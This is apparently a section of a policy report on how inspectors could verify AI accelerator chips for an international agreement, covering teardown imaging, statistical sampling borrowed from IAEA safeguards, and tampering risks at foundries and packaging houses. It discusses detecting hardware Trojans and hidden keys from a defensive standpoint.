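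5. Stitch the pictures together. Each one covers a tiny area, so the microscope takes a grid of overlapping pictures and software lines up the overlaps. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that rely on this kind of work, puts the number at up to 1,000.
6. Compare the result with the design.

The longer of two ways to make the comparison is to remove the wiring one layer at a time, photograph every layer and rebuild the whole netlist. An article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis describes how to check a chip this way when nobody trusts the factory. Before destroying the sample, the laboratory measures it thoroughly and keeps the results as a profile. If the recovered design matches the original, the laboratory can use the profile as a reference for testing other chips without damaging them.

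The short route is to go in from the back of the chip and photograph only the bottom layer, where the transistors are. This shows which cells the factory built but not how the wires above connect them. It is much less work, and it is the one with good public test results.

### Forty planted differences

Those results come from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) examined four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. (These numbers label manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits.) Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the researchers had the layouts as well as the chips themselves.

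Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos edited the layouts instead. The comparison software works the same way whether the chip or the layout has changed. He made ten edits per chip, and his colleagues had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. In four places the chip had a working cell where the edited layout showed filler, which only occupies the gaps between working cells, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the layout.

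The team milled each chip from the back, dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide and took several thousand pictures. A program corrected for the mirrored view from the back and for small stitching errors that had distorted the combined image. It then looked up the position of every cell in the layout and cut out the matching piece of the image.

The program used a different test for each kind of edit. It searched for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a working cell to the wires, where the layout showed filler. For each working cell in the layout, it compared the picture with that of another cell of the same type and flagged the cell if the two looked different.

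It found 37 of the 40 differences, made up of all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 swapped ones. The three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip. The table gives the figures from the team's conference talk, with those from a 2026 reanalysis in the last column.

| Chip | Cells | Hours of imaging | Differences found in 2023 | False alarms for swapped cells, 2023 | The same, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
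| 90 nm | 453,850 | about 34 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | about 23 | 10 of 10 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | about 53 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | about 36 | 7 of 10 | 343 | 91 |

The search for added cells produced another 21 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* rounds the total to 500 false alarms among "more than 1.5 million" cells. The talk's figure was 3.4 million cells, perhaps because it included the filler. With either figure, the program wrongly flagged fewer than four cells in 10,000.

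Dirt caused many of these errors. Puschner and colleagues traced 161 affected cells to dust or debris, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. They worked without a clean room or a microscope designed for imaging chips, and they expect both would improve the results.

The workload would be much larger for an AI chip. The 28 nm sample covered less than one square millimetre, and a large accelerator probably has at least a billion cells. At the same rate, a billion cells would take one microscope about 2.8 years, or ten microscopes a little over three months. Even the better 2026 method would produce about 62,000 false alarms, which would take one person about six months to check at a minute each.

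Inspectors would therefore probably start with the security block and the circuits that can reach it. Imaging a block of a million cells would take about a day and produce about 60 false alarms. This would leave most of the die unexamined, and inspectors would have to rely on the design review to identify which circuits can reach the block.

### Cells that look alike

The Bochum team published its images, layouts and code. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tried a new method on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their program records only where the vias are in each image. For each type of cell, it lines up 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, so it discards a speck of dust mistaken for a via in one image.

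The program then scores how well a cell fits a pattern by dividing the number of vias they share by the total number of distinct vias across the two. If the cell and the pattern have 16 distinct via positions between them and share 12, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. The program flags a cell when another type's pattern fits it clearly better than the pattern for the type named in the layout.

This method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the original program had missed. It did badly on the 65 nm chip, where it mistook bright flecks in the images for vias. The older method handled that chip well because it uses the whole image, so the paper suggests using both. The computation ran on a laptop. The slowest step, finding the vias in the 28 nm images, took 20 hours, and a person needed two to four hours per chip to check the patterns.

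However, the 2023 team placed its edits at random, and Dorschel and colleagues found that all four cell libraries contain some cells that have different functions but look identical or nearly identical in these images.

A better microscope would not remove the likeness, because it comes from how the foundry drew the cells. One proposal is for designers of high-assurance chips to leave such cells out. If no cell in the design has a lookalike, a swapped cell will stand out. In a test of this idea on a small processor design at 28 nm, banning nine types of cell increased the chip's area by 0.013% and affected timing and power by less than 0.05%.

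An agreement could adopt this rule with little work. Somebody has to analyse each cell library once, for which the foundry's own drawings are enough, and a program can then search any reference layout for banned cells. But the rule has to be in force before the design is finished, because replacing cells later means repeating much of the layout work. The foundry would also have to let the authority see its library. Dorschel and colleagues ask foundries to go further and give every type of cell its own via pattern.

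Banning lookalike cells makes it possible to see when one library cell has been swapped for another. Detecting changes to the silicon's chemistry that don't alter the shapes still requires slower and more expensive imaging.

### Storing the key where an inspector can see it

Neither study tried to read a key, but their results suggest that the chip should hold the authority's key hash in a structure whose ones and zeros look different in an image. This is an inference that has not been tested directly.

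A designer can wire a constant into the logic using two kinds of cell, one that always supplies a 1 and one that always supplies a 0. The reanalysis found that the two look identical in the 40 nm library, but usually differ in the number of vias in the other three libraries. If a chipmaker built the authority's hash from the 40 nm cells, an inspector could find where the hash should be but could not read it or any other constant stored the same way.

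The boot ROM is a better option. A ROM stores each bit as a small physical difference at a fixed position, and the ROM's designer chooses that difference. If a 1 has a via and a 0 has none, a picture shows the data directly. A hash that begins with the byte b1 (10110001 in binary) would appear as via, gap, via, via, gap, gap, gap, via. If the bits differ only in the chemistry of the silicon, an ordinary picture shows a uniform grid. An agreement could therefore require a visible difference. Comparing the picture with the layout would then check the key as well as the cells.

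Inspectors wouldn't need a perfect reading to recognise the authority's key. If they misread one bit in a thousand, they would make at least one mistake in a 384-bit hash about a third of the time. But the hash of a different key would differ from the right one in about 192 bits, and a forger would need about 2³²⁰ attempts to find a key whose hash came within ten bits of the authority's. A reading with two or three mismatches is therefore almost certainly the right hash with those bits misread, and inspectors should be able to confirm this by reading them again.

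Fuses are harder to check because the reference layout shows them blank, so a chip with an extra key in its fuses still matches the layout. Inspectors would have to read the values stored in the fuses and compare them with the declared ones.

Whether inspectors can read a chip's fuses depends on the type of fuse. Some fuses are thin strips of metal or similar material, and the writing current leaves a gap or other damage that a microscope can show. Others, called antifuses, store a bit by breaking through a very thin insulating film, which leaves much less to see. Chipmakers have good reason to prefer antifuses for device secrets because they are hard to read. A sensible compromise would be to store the public key hashes in a kind of memory that inspectors can read and the secrets in a kind that is hard to read. An authority that adapted Caliptra would have to ask each chipmaker which kind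 it had used.

Other instruments might help with the resistant kind. *Physical Assurance and Inspection of Electronics*, from FICS Research, a hardware-security institute at the University of Florida, describes imaging chips with helium ions instead of electrons. The ions leave a positive charge on parts of the chip that have no electrical connection to ground, and those parts look dark, so the image shows electrical differences as well as shapes. The institute proposes this method for checking filler cells. An authority would need to test it on real fuse arrays before relying on it to read keys.

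### Looking without destroying the chip

If inspectors could see inside a chip without harming it, they could check any chip and then return it to use. Infrared light and X-rays both pass through silicon well enough to try this.

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors can still detect a little light. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, uses this overlap in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) to photograph chips through the back of the silicon. At 1,000 nm the sensor keeps about a tenth of its best sensitivity, and 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the image is roughly 100 times dimmer than a normal photograph. A longer exposure or a brighter lamp compensates. The method works on a chip already attached to its circuit board, provided the back of the silicon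 is exposed.

Light can't show details much smaller than half its wavelength, so an infrared picture shows a chip's blocks but not its individual gates. Inspectors who had taken one chip apart could still photograph others from the same delivery and check that their blocks were arranged the same way, though a single extra cell would not show up.

A laser can reveal more if the chip is running. FICS Research describes a method called SPARTA that shines a laser through the back of the chip and maps the places that switch in time with its clock. Software compares the map with the clock wiring in the design. The institute says the method finds every addition, removal or change among the chip's clocked memory elements, and has shown this on a 28 nm device. A key wired in as a constant never switches, so this method would probably miss it.

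X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible light, so they can show much finer detail. An X-ray scan takes pictures from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional model, as in a hospital CT scan. The difficulty is getting enough X-rays. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) note in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that the number needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so seeing details ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many.

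This is why the sharpest images come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm at the Swiss Light Source. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* puts the technique's previous limit at about 15 nm, too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. *LamNI* describes another synchrotron instrument, which images flat samples at an angle and can cover a larger area by stitching scans together.

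Laboratory X-ray machines are improving too. At NIST, the American standards agency, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) modified an electron microscope so that its beam produces X-rays in a thin layer of platinum on the sample itself. They report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that a new detector cut the time needed to scan one small region from about 240 hours to ten, and that two hours might have been enough.

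| Method | Smallest detail | Equipment | What it has covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared photograph | about 500 nm, from the wavelength | Camera sensor and infrared lamp | A whole chip on its board |
| Laser probing (FICS Research) | under 1,000 nm | Laser microscope, with the chip running | A 28 nm device |
| Commercial X-ray scanners (Fonseca and colleagues) | 300 to 1,000 nm | Laboratory instrument | Various samples |
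| NIST's X-ray microscope (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75 to 80 nm | Modified electron microscope | About 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip |
| Angled synchrotron scan (*LamNI*) | 18.9 nm | Synchrotron | About 49 × 49 × 8 micrometres of a 16 nm chip, and up to 12 × 12 mm by stitching |
| Synchrotron scan (Paul Scherrer Institute) | 4 nm | Synchrotron | A small part of a chip |

The main problem with the finer methods is how little of a chip they can scan in a reasonable time. The NIST team thinned its sample until only six layers, about 3.3 micrometres of circuitry, remained. Scanning those layers across one square millimetre would take more than three years at ten hours per region, or about seven and a half months at two hours. Fattaruso reports in Physics Today that the Swiss scan took 40 hours and that a stronger X-ray beam could in theory reduce this to one hour.

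An earlier NIST paper, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), explains that the chip stops working during preparation, and that the method is "non-destructive" in the sense that the measurement can be repeated. In a dispute, two rival governments could therefore scan the same piece of silicon one after the other. After a teardown, the second government can only look at the first one's pictures or ask for another chip.

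Aidukas and Phillips, who worked on the 4 nm scan, list the ability to image intact dies as an advantage of X-rays and mention scanning a chip while it operates as a future possibility. For now, infrared and laser methods can examine a working chip in coarse detail, but inspectors have to destroy a sample to check individual cells.

### Chips at 5 nm and below

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and H20 on its 5 nm family of processes, and newer accelerators use processes at least as advanced. No public study seems to have compared an AI accelerator, or any other chip at 5 nm or below, cell by cell with its reference layout.

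Published research mostly deals with much older chips. Karadağ and colleagues could plot the manufacturing generation of the chips studied in 40 papers on taking chips apart. Most of these papers covered the 180 nm to 28 nm generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered chips with FinFETs, the upright transistors that arrived at 22 nm and are used in the H100. None covered gate-all-around transistors, which began to replace FinFETs around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify current generations of chips.

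Karadağ and colleagues' conclusion applies to published research, and private laboratories may be able to do more. Commercial firms take recent chips apart for competitors and patent holders. The paper also notes that the equipment costs millions of dollars and is used in practice mostly for national-security and supply-chain work. The governments most likely to doubt a rival's chips may therefore already have capable laboratories. They have little reason to reveal how well these work, so other governments would have to trust what they report.

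Published results are also hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the work behind all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had released, and reproduced the main results for only seven. An inspectorate that relied on this literature would have to rebuild most of the methods and test them itself.

The Swiss scan of a sample from a commercial 7 nm process is the best evidence that chips with finer features can be imaged. It resolved the wires and transistors of a chip only a generation or so older than the H100. But the scientists were mapping a small volume, not looking for differences from a layout, so the scan gives no detection rate.

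The shortcut of photographing a chip's cells from the back may also become harder. Some of the newest processes, including Intel's 18A, put the power wiring on the back of the wafer. A laboratory would have to remove that metal without damaging the much thinner silicon underneath before it could photograph the cells. An accelerator's package holds stacks of memory and sometimes several logic dies, each of which needs a separate teardown.

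A chipmaker and an inspectorate could measure how well these methods work on a current accelerator without making any special chips. To repeat the Bochum exercise, the chipmaker would secretly edit its layout of the security block in a few dozen places, give the inspectors the edited layout and some ordinary chips, and count how many edits they found. Edits chosen to be hard to find would be more informative than random ones. The chipmaker would have to show part of its layout to outsiders, which it might accept for a security block whose design was already public.

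## How many chips would have to be inspected?

Inspectors can destroy only a small share of the chips a factory makes. Whether that share is large enough depends mainly on how many chips are altered, which the inspectors don't know.

### The chance of catching one

Suppose every finished chip has the same chance, p, of going to the laboratory. One altered chip then escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are n altered chips, they all escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the inspectors pick at least one with probability

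1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small random sample of finished devices thoroughly, for example one in 1,000. If 1,000 chips are altered, the chance that none of them reaches the laboratory is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so the chance of picking at least one is 63%. (A footnote in their paper calls the formula the probability "of none being sampled". That is a slip in the wording, and their 63% is correct.)

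At the same sampling rate, the inspectors would pick at least one altered chip 9.5% of the time if there were 100 of them, and about 95% of the time if there were 3,000.

Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors image one sampled chip in ten, p for the imaging falls to one in 10,000, and the imaging has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered chips. The 9.5% figure is more relevant for chips with a well-hidden shadow key, which would probably pass the cheaper tests.

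The formula also gives the sample size. If a fraction f of all chips are altered, inspectors have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of m chips when (1 − f)^m is no more than 0.05. They need to inspect 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the batch, as long as it is much larger than the sample. But 1% of 30,000 chips is 300, and 1% of three million is 30,000, so the same 299 inspections could miss far more altered chips in the larger batch.

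If a small batch contained few altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy much of it to find one. According to *TPAD* (2015), a paper on a circuit design that resists hardware Trojans, a 99% probability of finding at least one of 50 altered chips among 100,000 requires destroying 8% of the batch. With five altered chips among 10,000, the figure is 58%. (Direct calculation gives slightly higher figures, 8.8% and 60%.) With a single altered chip, inspectors would have to destroy 99% of the batch for the same probability.

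The number of chips that would have to be inspected depends on what the cheater wants. Aarne and Petrie think that evading limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, while stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take only one. Random sampling is a reasonable defence against evading the limits but almost useless against stealing a model.

### When inspectors open the right chip and miss the change

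The calculation so far assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip once they open it. If they recognise it with probability q, p becomes p × q. The original Bochum comparison found seven of the ten planted differences on its 28 nm chip, which suggests a q of 0.7. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and 1,000 chips have been altered, the chance of detection falls from 63% to 50%. The sample needed to find a 1% rate of alteration grows from 299 chips to 427.

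This adjustment is right only if misses are independent, such as when a speck of dust hides a change on one sample. Some misses would happen every time. For example, changes to the silicon's chemistry are harder to see than changed wires and transistors, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). If the laboratory's method can't show a particular change, q is zero for that change, and the formula gives zero however many chips the inspectors open.

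The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, draws the same distinction for its measurements. According to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which stays constant from one measurement to the next.

An average recognition rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a laboratory always finds seven kinds of change and never finds three others. Its average is 70%, but a cheater who knew the laboratory's methods would choose one of those three and would not be caught. Opening more chips wouldn't help, but examining some of the sample with a different instrument might.

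A larger sample also produces more false alarms. If the laboratory wrongly reports a difference in 1 of every 100 honest chips, a sample of 300 honest chips has a 95% chance of producing at least one false report. The IAEA sets its false-alarm rate low, typically around 1%, and draws a follow-up sample when it finds a defect. An agreement on chips would need a similar follow-up, because a report that a company had planted a backdoor would be hard to withdraw.

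### Changes in every chip and changes in a few

A change in the mask appears in every chip made with it, so inspectors need to open only a few chips. They need more than one mainly in case a sample gets damaged.

However, a foundry could make a second mask and use it for only part of the order. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) assumes such an attacker and concludes that taking a few chips apart can't show that the whole batch is free of Trojans. A second set of masks for an advanced chip is expensive, but a government might well pay for it.

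Inspectors could look for a second mask cheaply by examining dies that failed the wafer test, which can't be sold but were printed with the same masks as the good dies beside them. A sample spread over all the wafers would probably catch a foundry that had switched masks for some of them. This is an inference from how factories work, and no published scheme seems to have tried it.

Failed dies can't reveal changes made later, in the fuses or during packaging, and those changes may affect only one customer's chips. Inspectors have to sample finished chips to find them. They can read the visible fuses in every chip without damaging it, so p is one for anything stored there. They need the destructive sample for places that firmware can't read.

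### Who draws the sample

The formula works only if an altered chip is as likely to go to the laboratory as any other. If the chipmaker picks the samples, it can pick unaltered ones, and inspecting 10,000 of them would prove nothing about the rest. Taking every thousandth chip isn't safe either, because a chipmaker that knew the pattern could alter only the chips in between.

The chipmaker must also commit to a full list of its chips before it learns which ones the inspectors want. The IAEA does something similar at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator files its production data in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. For chips, the signed factory log could serve as the list, and the draw could go like this:

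1. Each participating government picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. The chipmaker finishes the batch and publishes the log.
3. The governments reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. A program hashes the numbers together with each chip's identifier and reads the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 0.001, the chip goes to the laboratory.

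As long as at least one government keeps its number secret until the third step, the chipmaker can't predict the draw. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. Inspectors would have to collect the chosen chips themselves and check each one's identity key, so that nobody could substitute another chip on the way.

Aarne and Petrie would also send each customer a random selection of devices, so that someone who had compromised a batch could not arrange to buy it. They would also randomly choose the laboratory that tests the guarantee processors from each production line.

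Delivering chips to customers at random makes a targeted attack much harder. Suppose a customer buys 3,000 chips from a run of 300,000, and a cheat wants 1,000 of them to be altered. A cheat who controls deliveries needs to alter only those 1,000 chips, and inspecting one chip in 1,000 across the run has the usual 63% chance of finding one. If deliveries are random, the customer receives only about 1% of the altered chips, so the cheat would have to alter 100,000, a third of the run. Inspecting a dozen chips at random would then find an altered one more than 99% of the time.

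Random delivery wouldn't work for a model made for one market, such as the H20, which Nvidia made for China. Inspectors would have to sample such a model separately. The agreement would also have to let inspectors sample chips delivered to the chipmaker's own country, since that country's government would need altered chips at home if it wanted to break the rules.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

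The IAEA can't measure every container of uranium, so it sorts the containers into groups of similar items and samples each group. It sets out to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) uses 75 kg of uranium-235 as that quantity for enriched uranium. If each cylinder holds 60 kg of uranium-235, a cheat has to tamper with at least two to divert that much.

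The agency then calculates:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the smallest number a cheat would have to alter, and β is the highest chance the agency will accept of missing every altered item. With 500 cylinders, D = 2 and β = 0.5, the sample is 147 cylinders. This is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it exceeds the exact sample size by at most three in the cases that matter for safeguards.

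The agency usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. Even 20% can be useful, because inspections are also meant to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. A chipmaker that altered chips in ten successive orders, with a 20% risk of detection each time, would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once.

An agreement on AI chips would need its own significant quantity, presumably the number of altered chips, D, that together provide a dangerous amount of computing power. D would fall as chips improved. If a new chip did the work of five old ones, D would be a fifth as large, and inspectors would have to open about five times as many chips.

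Bevill and colleagues also assume that the cheat knows the sampling plan and chooses whatever is hardest to detect. In their example, a hypothetical enrichment plant, the cheat does best by almost emptying one enriched cylinder and taking the rest from depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of picking the emptied one, and their overall chance of detection is 11.2%. Similarly, a cheat with several chip models or factories to choose from would favour whichever the inspectors sampled least.

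### What the destroyed chips would cost

Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At that price, an order of 300,000 chips, the size of the H20 order, would cost $16.5 billion. Sampling one chip in 1,000 would destroy 300 of them, worth $16.5 million.

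The table applies the IAEA formula to an order of that size, assuming that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open.

| Altered chips that would matter | Sample for 20% detection | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% | Price of the 90% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 669 | 2,073 | 6,829 | $376 million |
| 1,000 | 67 | 208 | 690 | $38 million |
| 10,000 | 7 | 21 | 70 | $3.9 million |

The most expensive sample in the table would cost 2.3% of the order's price, and the 690-chip sample about 0.2%. The chipmaker would lose less than that because the price includes its profit, though a chip is worth the full price to customers who are waiting for one.

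Laboratory time may be a tighter limit than money. If imaging each security block takes about a day, 690 chips would keep ten microscopes busy for ten weeks. Preparing the samples would take more time, and checking the false alarms, at about an hour per chip, would add 690 hours. Inspectors also need results before the chips go into service, or at least before anyone relies on them, because a finding a year later would concern chips already running in data centres.

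## How much would still rest on trust in foundries and packaging houses?

Opening sample chips lets inspectors check the work of the foundry and the mask shop, and part of the work of the packaging house. Three other kinds of company handle a chip or its parts before it reaches a data centre, and each could alter something different. The table leaves out the designer because a shadow key in the approved design would pass every check listed.

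| Company | What it could alter | Check most likely to catch it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask shop | Any layer, and so the circuits and boot ROM of every chip printed with that mask | Comparing a few opened chips with the reference layout | Swaps between cells that look alike |
| Foundry | The same, plus the chemistry of the silicon, a second mask set for part of an order, and wafers made off the record | Opening chips from many wafers, and accounting for every die | Chemical changes, and an unknown share of other changes at 5 nm and below |
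| Wafer-test site | Fuse values, lifecycle states, and which dies it reports as failures | Witnessing the key programming, then reading back and locking the fuses | Copies of unlock codes, and fuses that nobody can read |
| Packaging house | Which dies go into the package, the wiring between them, and any extra part | Checking each die's identity key against the factory log, X-raying packages, and opening some | A small added part in a few packages |
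| Memory supplier | The logic die at the bottom of each memory stack | Opening sample stacks, if the supplier shares its layout | Reading or changing data on its way to and from the processor |
| Server assembler | The circuit board, the firmware stored on it, and the accelerator itself, by substitution | Signature checks at boot, and a signed report compared with the log | Parts on the board that read traffic, and use of leaked debug keys |

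The same company may appear in several rows. *ToSHI*, a survey of threats to multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, names TSMC both as a foundry and as a packaging and testing company. If one company does both jobs, nobody at the packaging stage has a reason to report what happened at the foundry.

### How much room a foundry has

To add a circuit to a finished layout, a foundry needs empty space for it, room to route its wires, and access to a security-critical wire. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that counts the places where all three are available. The team ran it on more than 60 layouts of three designs, most of them protected by published defences. Some defences made no difference, and the better ones still left tens to thousands of ways to insert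 a known attack.

The foundry also can't enlarge the chip, because the customer would notice. Moving existing circuits to make room for extra circuitry could break their timing or delay an order that normally takes about three months.

The defences use up spare space. A designer can pack the whole layout more tightly, or fill the gaps near important circuits with cells whose removal would be noticeable. Filling every gap on a chip leaves too little room for the wires, but an agreement could require every gap to be filled in the security block and its surroundings. The Bochum experiment showed that inspectors are also good at spotting working cells put in place of filler.

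Trippel and colleagues assume that a trusted party tests the finished chips, and they consider only added circuits, not swapped or chemically altered ones. The authority itself would have to arrange the trusted testing.

### Parts added after the silicon was inspected

An accelerator's logic dies and memory stacks often sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose wires connect them. The packaging house assembles these parts after the foundry has finished, so inspectors could approve every die and still know little about the package.

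Suppose the security block is on one die and signals a processor on another when new firmware passes its checks. A part added to the wires between the dies could send the same signal for firmware that failed, and every original die would still match its reference layout.

Designers have sometimes left links between dies unprotected because they lie inside the package. AMD disclosed one case in its *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*. Anyone who took apart the package of one of these programmable chips and reached the connections between its dies could read the chip's configuration unencrypted. An agreement could avoid this by requiring dies to encrypt and authenticate the security messages they send each other.

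Memory suppliers have become more important too. The bottom die of a memory stack is a logic chip that handles all the stack's traffic, and Samsung makes the one for HBM4, its newest generation, on its own 4 nm process, according to a Korean report on the memory market, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A malicious bottom die could supply approved firmware while the security block checked the signature, then different code when the processor ran it. The chip can prevent this by copying security firmware onto the processor die first, then checking and running only that copy.

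On ordinary servers the memory is outside the processor's package, where an attacker can reach it more easily. In 2025 researchers placed a device costing less than $50 between an AMD server processor and its memory and used it to break the processor's protection of customers' data. Both AMD and Intel responded that they had not designed these protections to resist physical attacks. On an accelerator with memory in the package, an attacker would have to do something similar at the packaging house or the memory supplier, or take a finished package apart.

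### What inspectors can see in a package

Xi, Khan and colleagues, in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, reviewed the ways to check such packages in 2022. They warn that a packaging house could add a malicious component, and find that none of the non-destructive methods checks everything:

- Ordinary cameras and microscopes are quick and cheap but show only the surface.
- Ultrasound scans a package a few centimetres across in minutes and shows details down to several micrometres. But it reaches only a shallow depth at that sharpness, and the package has to go into liquid, which may damage it.
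- A flat X-ray image passes through the whole package but piles all the layers on top of one another. A three-dimensional scan separates them. X-rays can also corrupt the contents of some memory chips.

A three-dimensional scan should reveal an extra die, since even a small die is much larger than the smallest details such scans can show. It would not reveal a die swapped for another of the same size with the same connections. To detect a swap, inspectors need either the die's identity key or a microscope.

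Using a microscope requires opening the package and thinning each die from the back, as the Bochum team did. Xi and colleagues' method has to keep the surface level to within 100 nm.

The work also grows with the number of dies. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida has proposed independent "provers" who would receive a die's layout in confidence and compare it with photographs of the die. He estimated that this would take about 30 hours and hoped to reduce it to ten (Edwards 2021, *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation*). At 30 hours each, the ten logic dies alone in a package with two processor dies and eight memory stacks would take 300 hours. The large processor dies would probably take longer.

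The provers would need every supplier's layout, including the memory maker's. A company that buys dies normally doesn't get the layouts or test data for them. Vashistha and colleagues found no common standard and no independent body for validating such dies, so an authority would have to create both.

### Binding the dies together

If each die has its own identity key, the dies can check one another. Edwards describes a version in which a security module questions every die in the package at start-up. For an accelerator under an agreement, it could work like this:

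1. At wafer test, each die generates a key pair, and the factory log records the public key.
2. After assembly, the security block asks each neighbouring die to sign a random number. It stores their public keys in fuses, and the factory locks them.
3. At every boot the security block repeats the question and refuses to start if a different key answers.
4. The security block includes its neighbours' keys in its signed report, so a remote verifier can compare them with the log.

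A die swapped during assembly would not match the log, and one swapped later would stop the chip from booting. But these checks don't detect an added part that has no key and is never queried, or a hidden circuit in a die whose key is correct.

It also matters who carries out the second step. Tashdid and Farheen (2025), in *SAFE-SiP*, point out that existing schemes assume the company assembling the package is honest, and that these schemes expose the dies' identifying data to other suppliers. Their alternative lets the parties check the data jointly without any of them seeing it. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, spread the check over several dies so no single die has to be trusted.

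*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, moves the check into the interposer. Two signals race along paths of equal length, and tiny manufacturing differences decide which arrives first. Each interposer therefore has its own pattern of winners, which is hard to copy. To look for tampering, the circuit speeds up the losing path one step at a time and counts the steps until it wins. If most pairs of paths need three or four steps and one needs nine, something on that pair's slower path is probably delaying the signal.

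This method would address the packaging house's best opportunity for tampering, which is to attach something to the wires. But it has been tested only in simulation. It requires interposers with adjustable wiring, which are still mostly at the research stage, and a trustworthy setting for the first measurements. It also doesn't cover dies with malicious circuits inside.

### A shield over the back of the chip

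AMD's Versal TR chips, announced in 2026, are a commercial step towards binding dies. These programmable chips are for customers such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD covers the entire back of the main die by bonding a second die full of sensors to it. If someone tampers with the sensor die or removes it, the chip won't boot. AMD also advertises "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but hasn't explained the term. It may mean that each sensor die works only with its own main die.

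The back of the die needs protection because most high-performance chips sit face down in the package, which exposes their silicon to infrared probing. AMD acknowledged an optical attack on an older family of chips in its September 2026 security bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*. The attacker needs unrestricted access to the back of the die and specialist laboratory equipment.

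Inspectors need the same access to the back of the chip for infrared photography, laser probing and milling. With a shield in place, infrared photographs would mostly show the shield's wiring. Laser probing needs a running chip, and a Versal TR chip stops booting once the shield is removed. A shield of this kind would therefore rule out most nondestructive ways of examining a chip's layout.

Destructive inspection should still work, since a sample doesn't have to run while a microscope photographs it. But the laboratory would have to remove one more die without damaging the thin silicon beneath. The shield is also an active circuit attached to the main die, so it would need its own reference layout and samples.

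Every Versal TR part has an unshielded counterpart with the same logic. Inspectors could examine that instead, but they wouldn't know whether the die under the shield was the same. It would be better to sample the wafers before AMD, or any other maker, attached the shields. If the factory had logged each die's identity key at wafer test, a signed report could later show that the die under a shield came from an inspected wafer.

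Nobody outside AMD can test the shield yet, because samples are not due until the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that the tamper-resistant shield is not tamper-proof and protects only against specified attacks.

### The flexHEG plan for overseeing production

The fullest published plan for watching the factories is in the flexHEG work. Aarne and Petrie designed it mainly for the guarantee processor, the small chip that would enforce an agreement's rules. An international body, the member states or both would carry it out:

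- Manufacturing machines would make only the approved design, as far as feasible. Switching a machine to another design would need permission from a representative of the international body.
- Every site would have cameras, strict access controls and resident inspectors, for example one from each major bloc at all times. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and a random draw would decide which test site received the chips from each production line.
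- Chips and components would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
- Laboratories would test a small random sample of finished devices in depth, including whether each one disables itself when someone tampers with it.
- Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to compromise the process and would earn rewards for succeeding.

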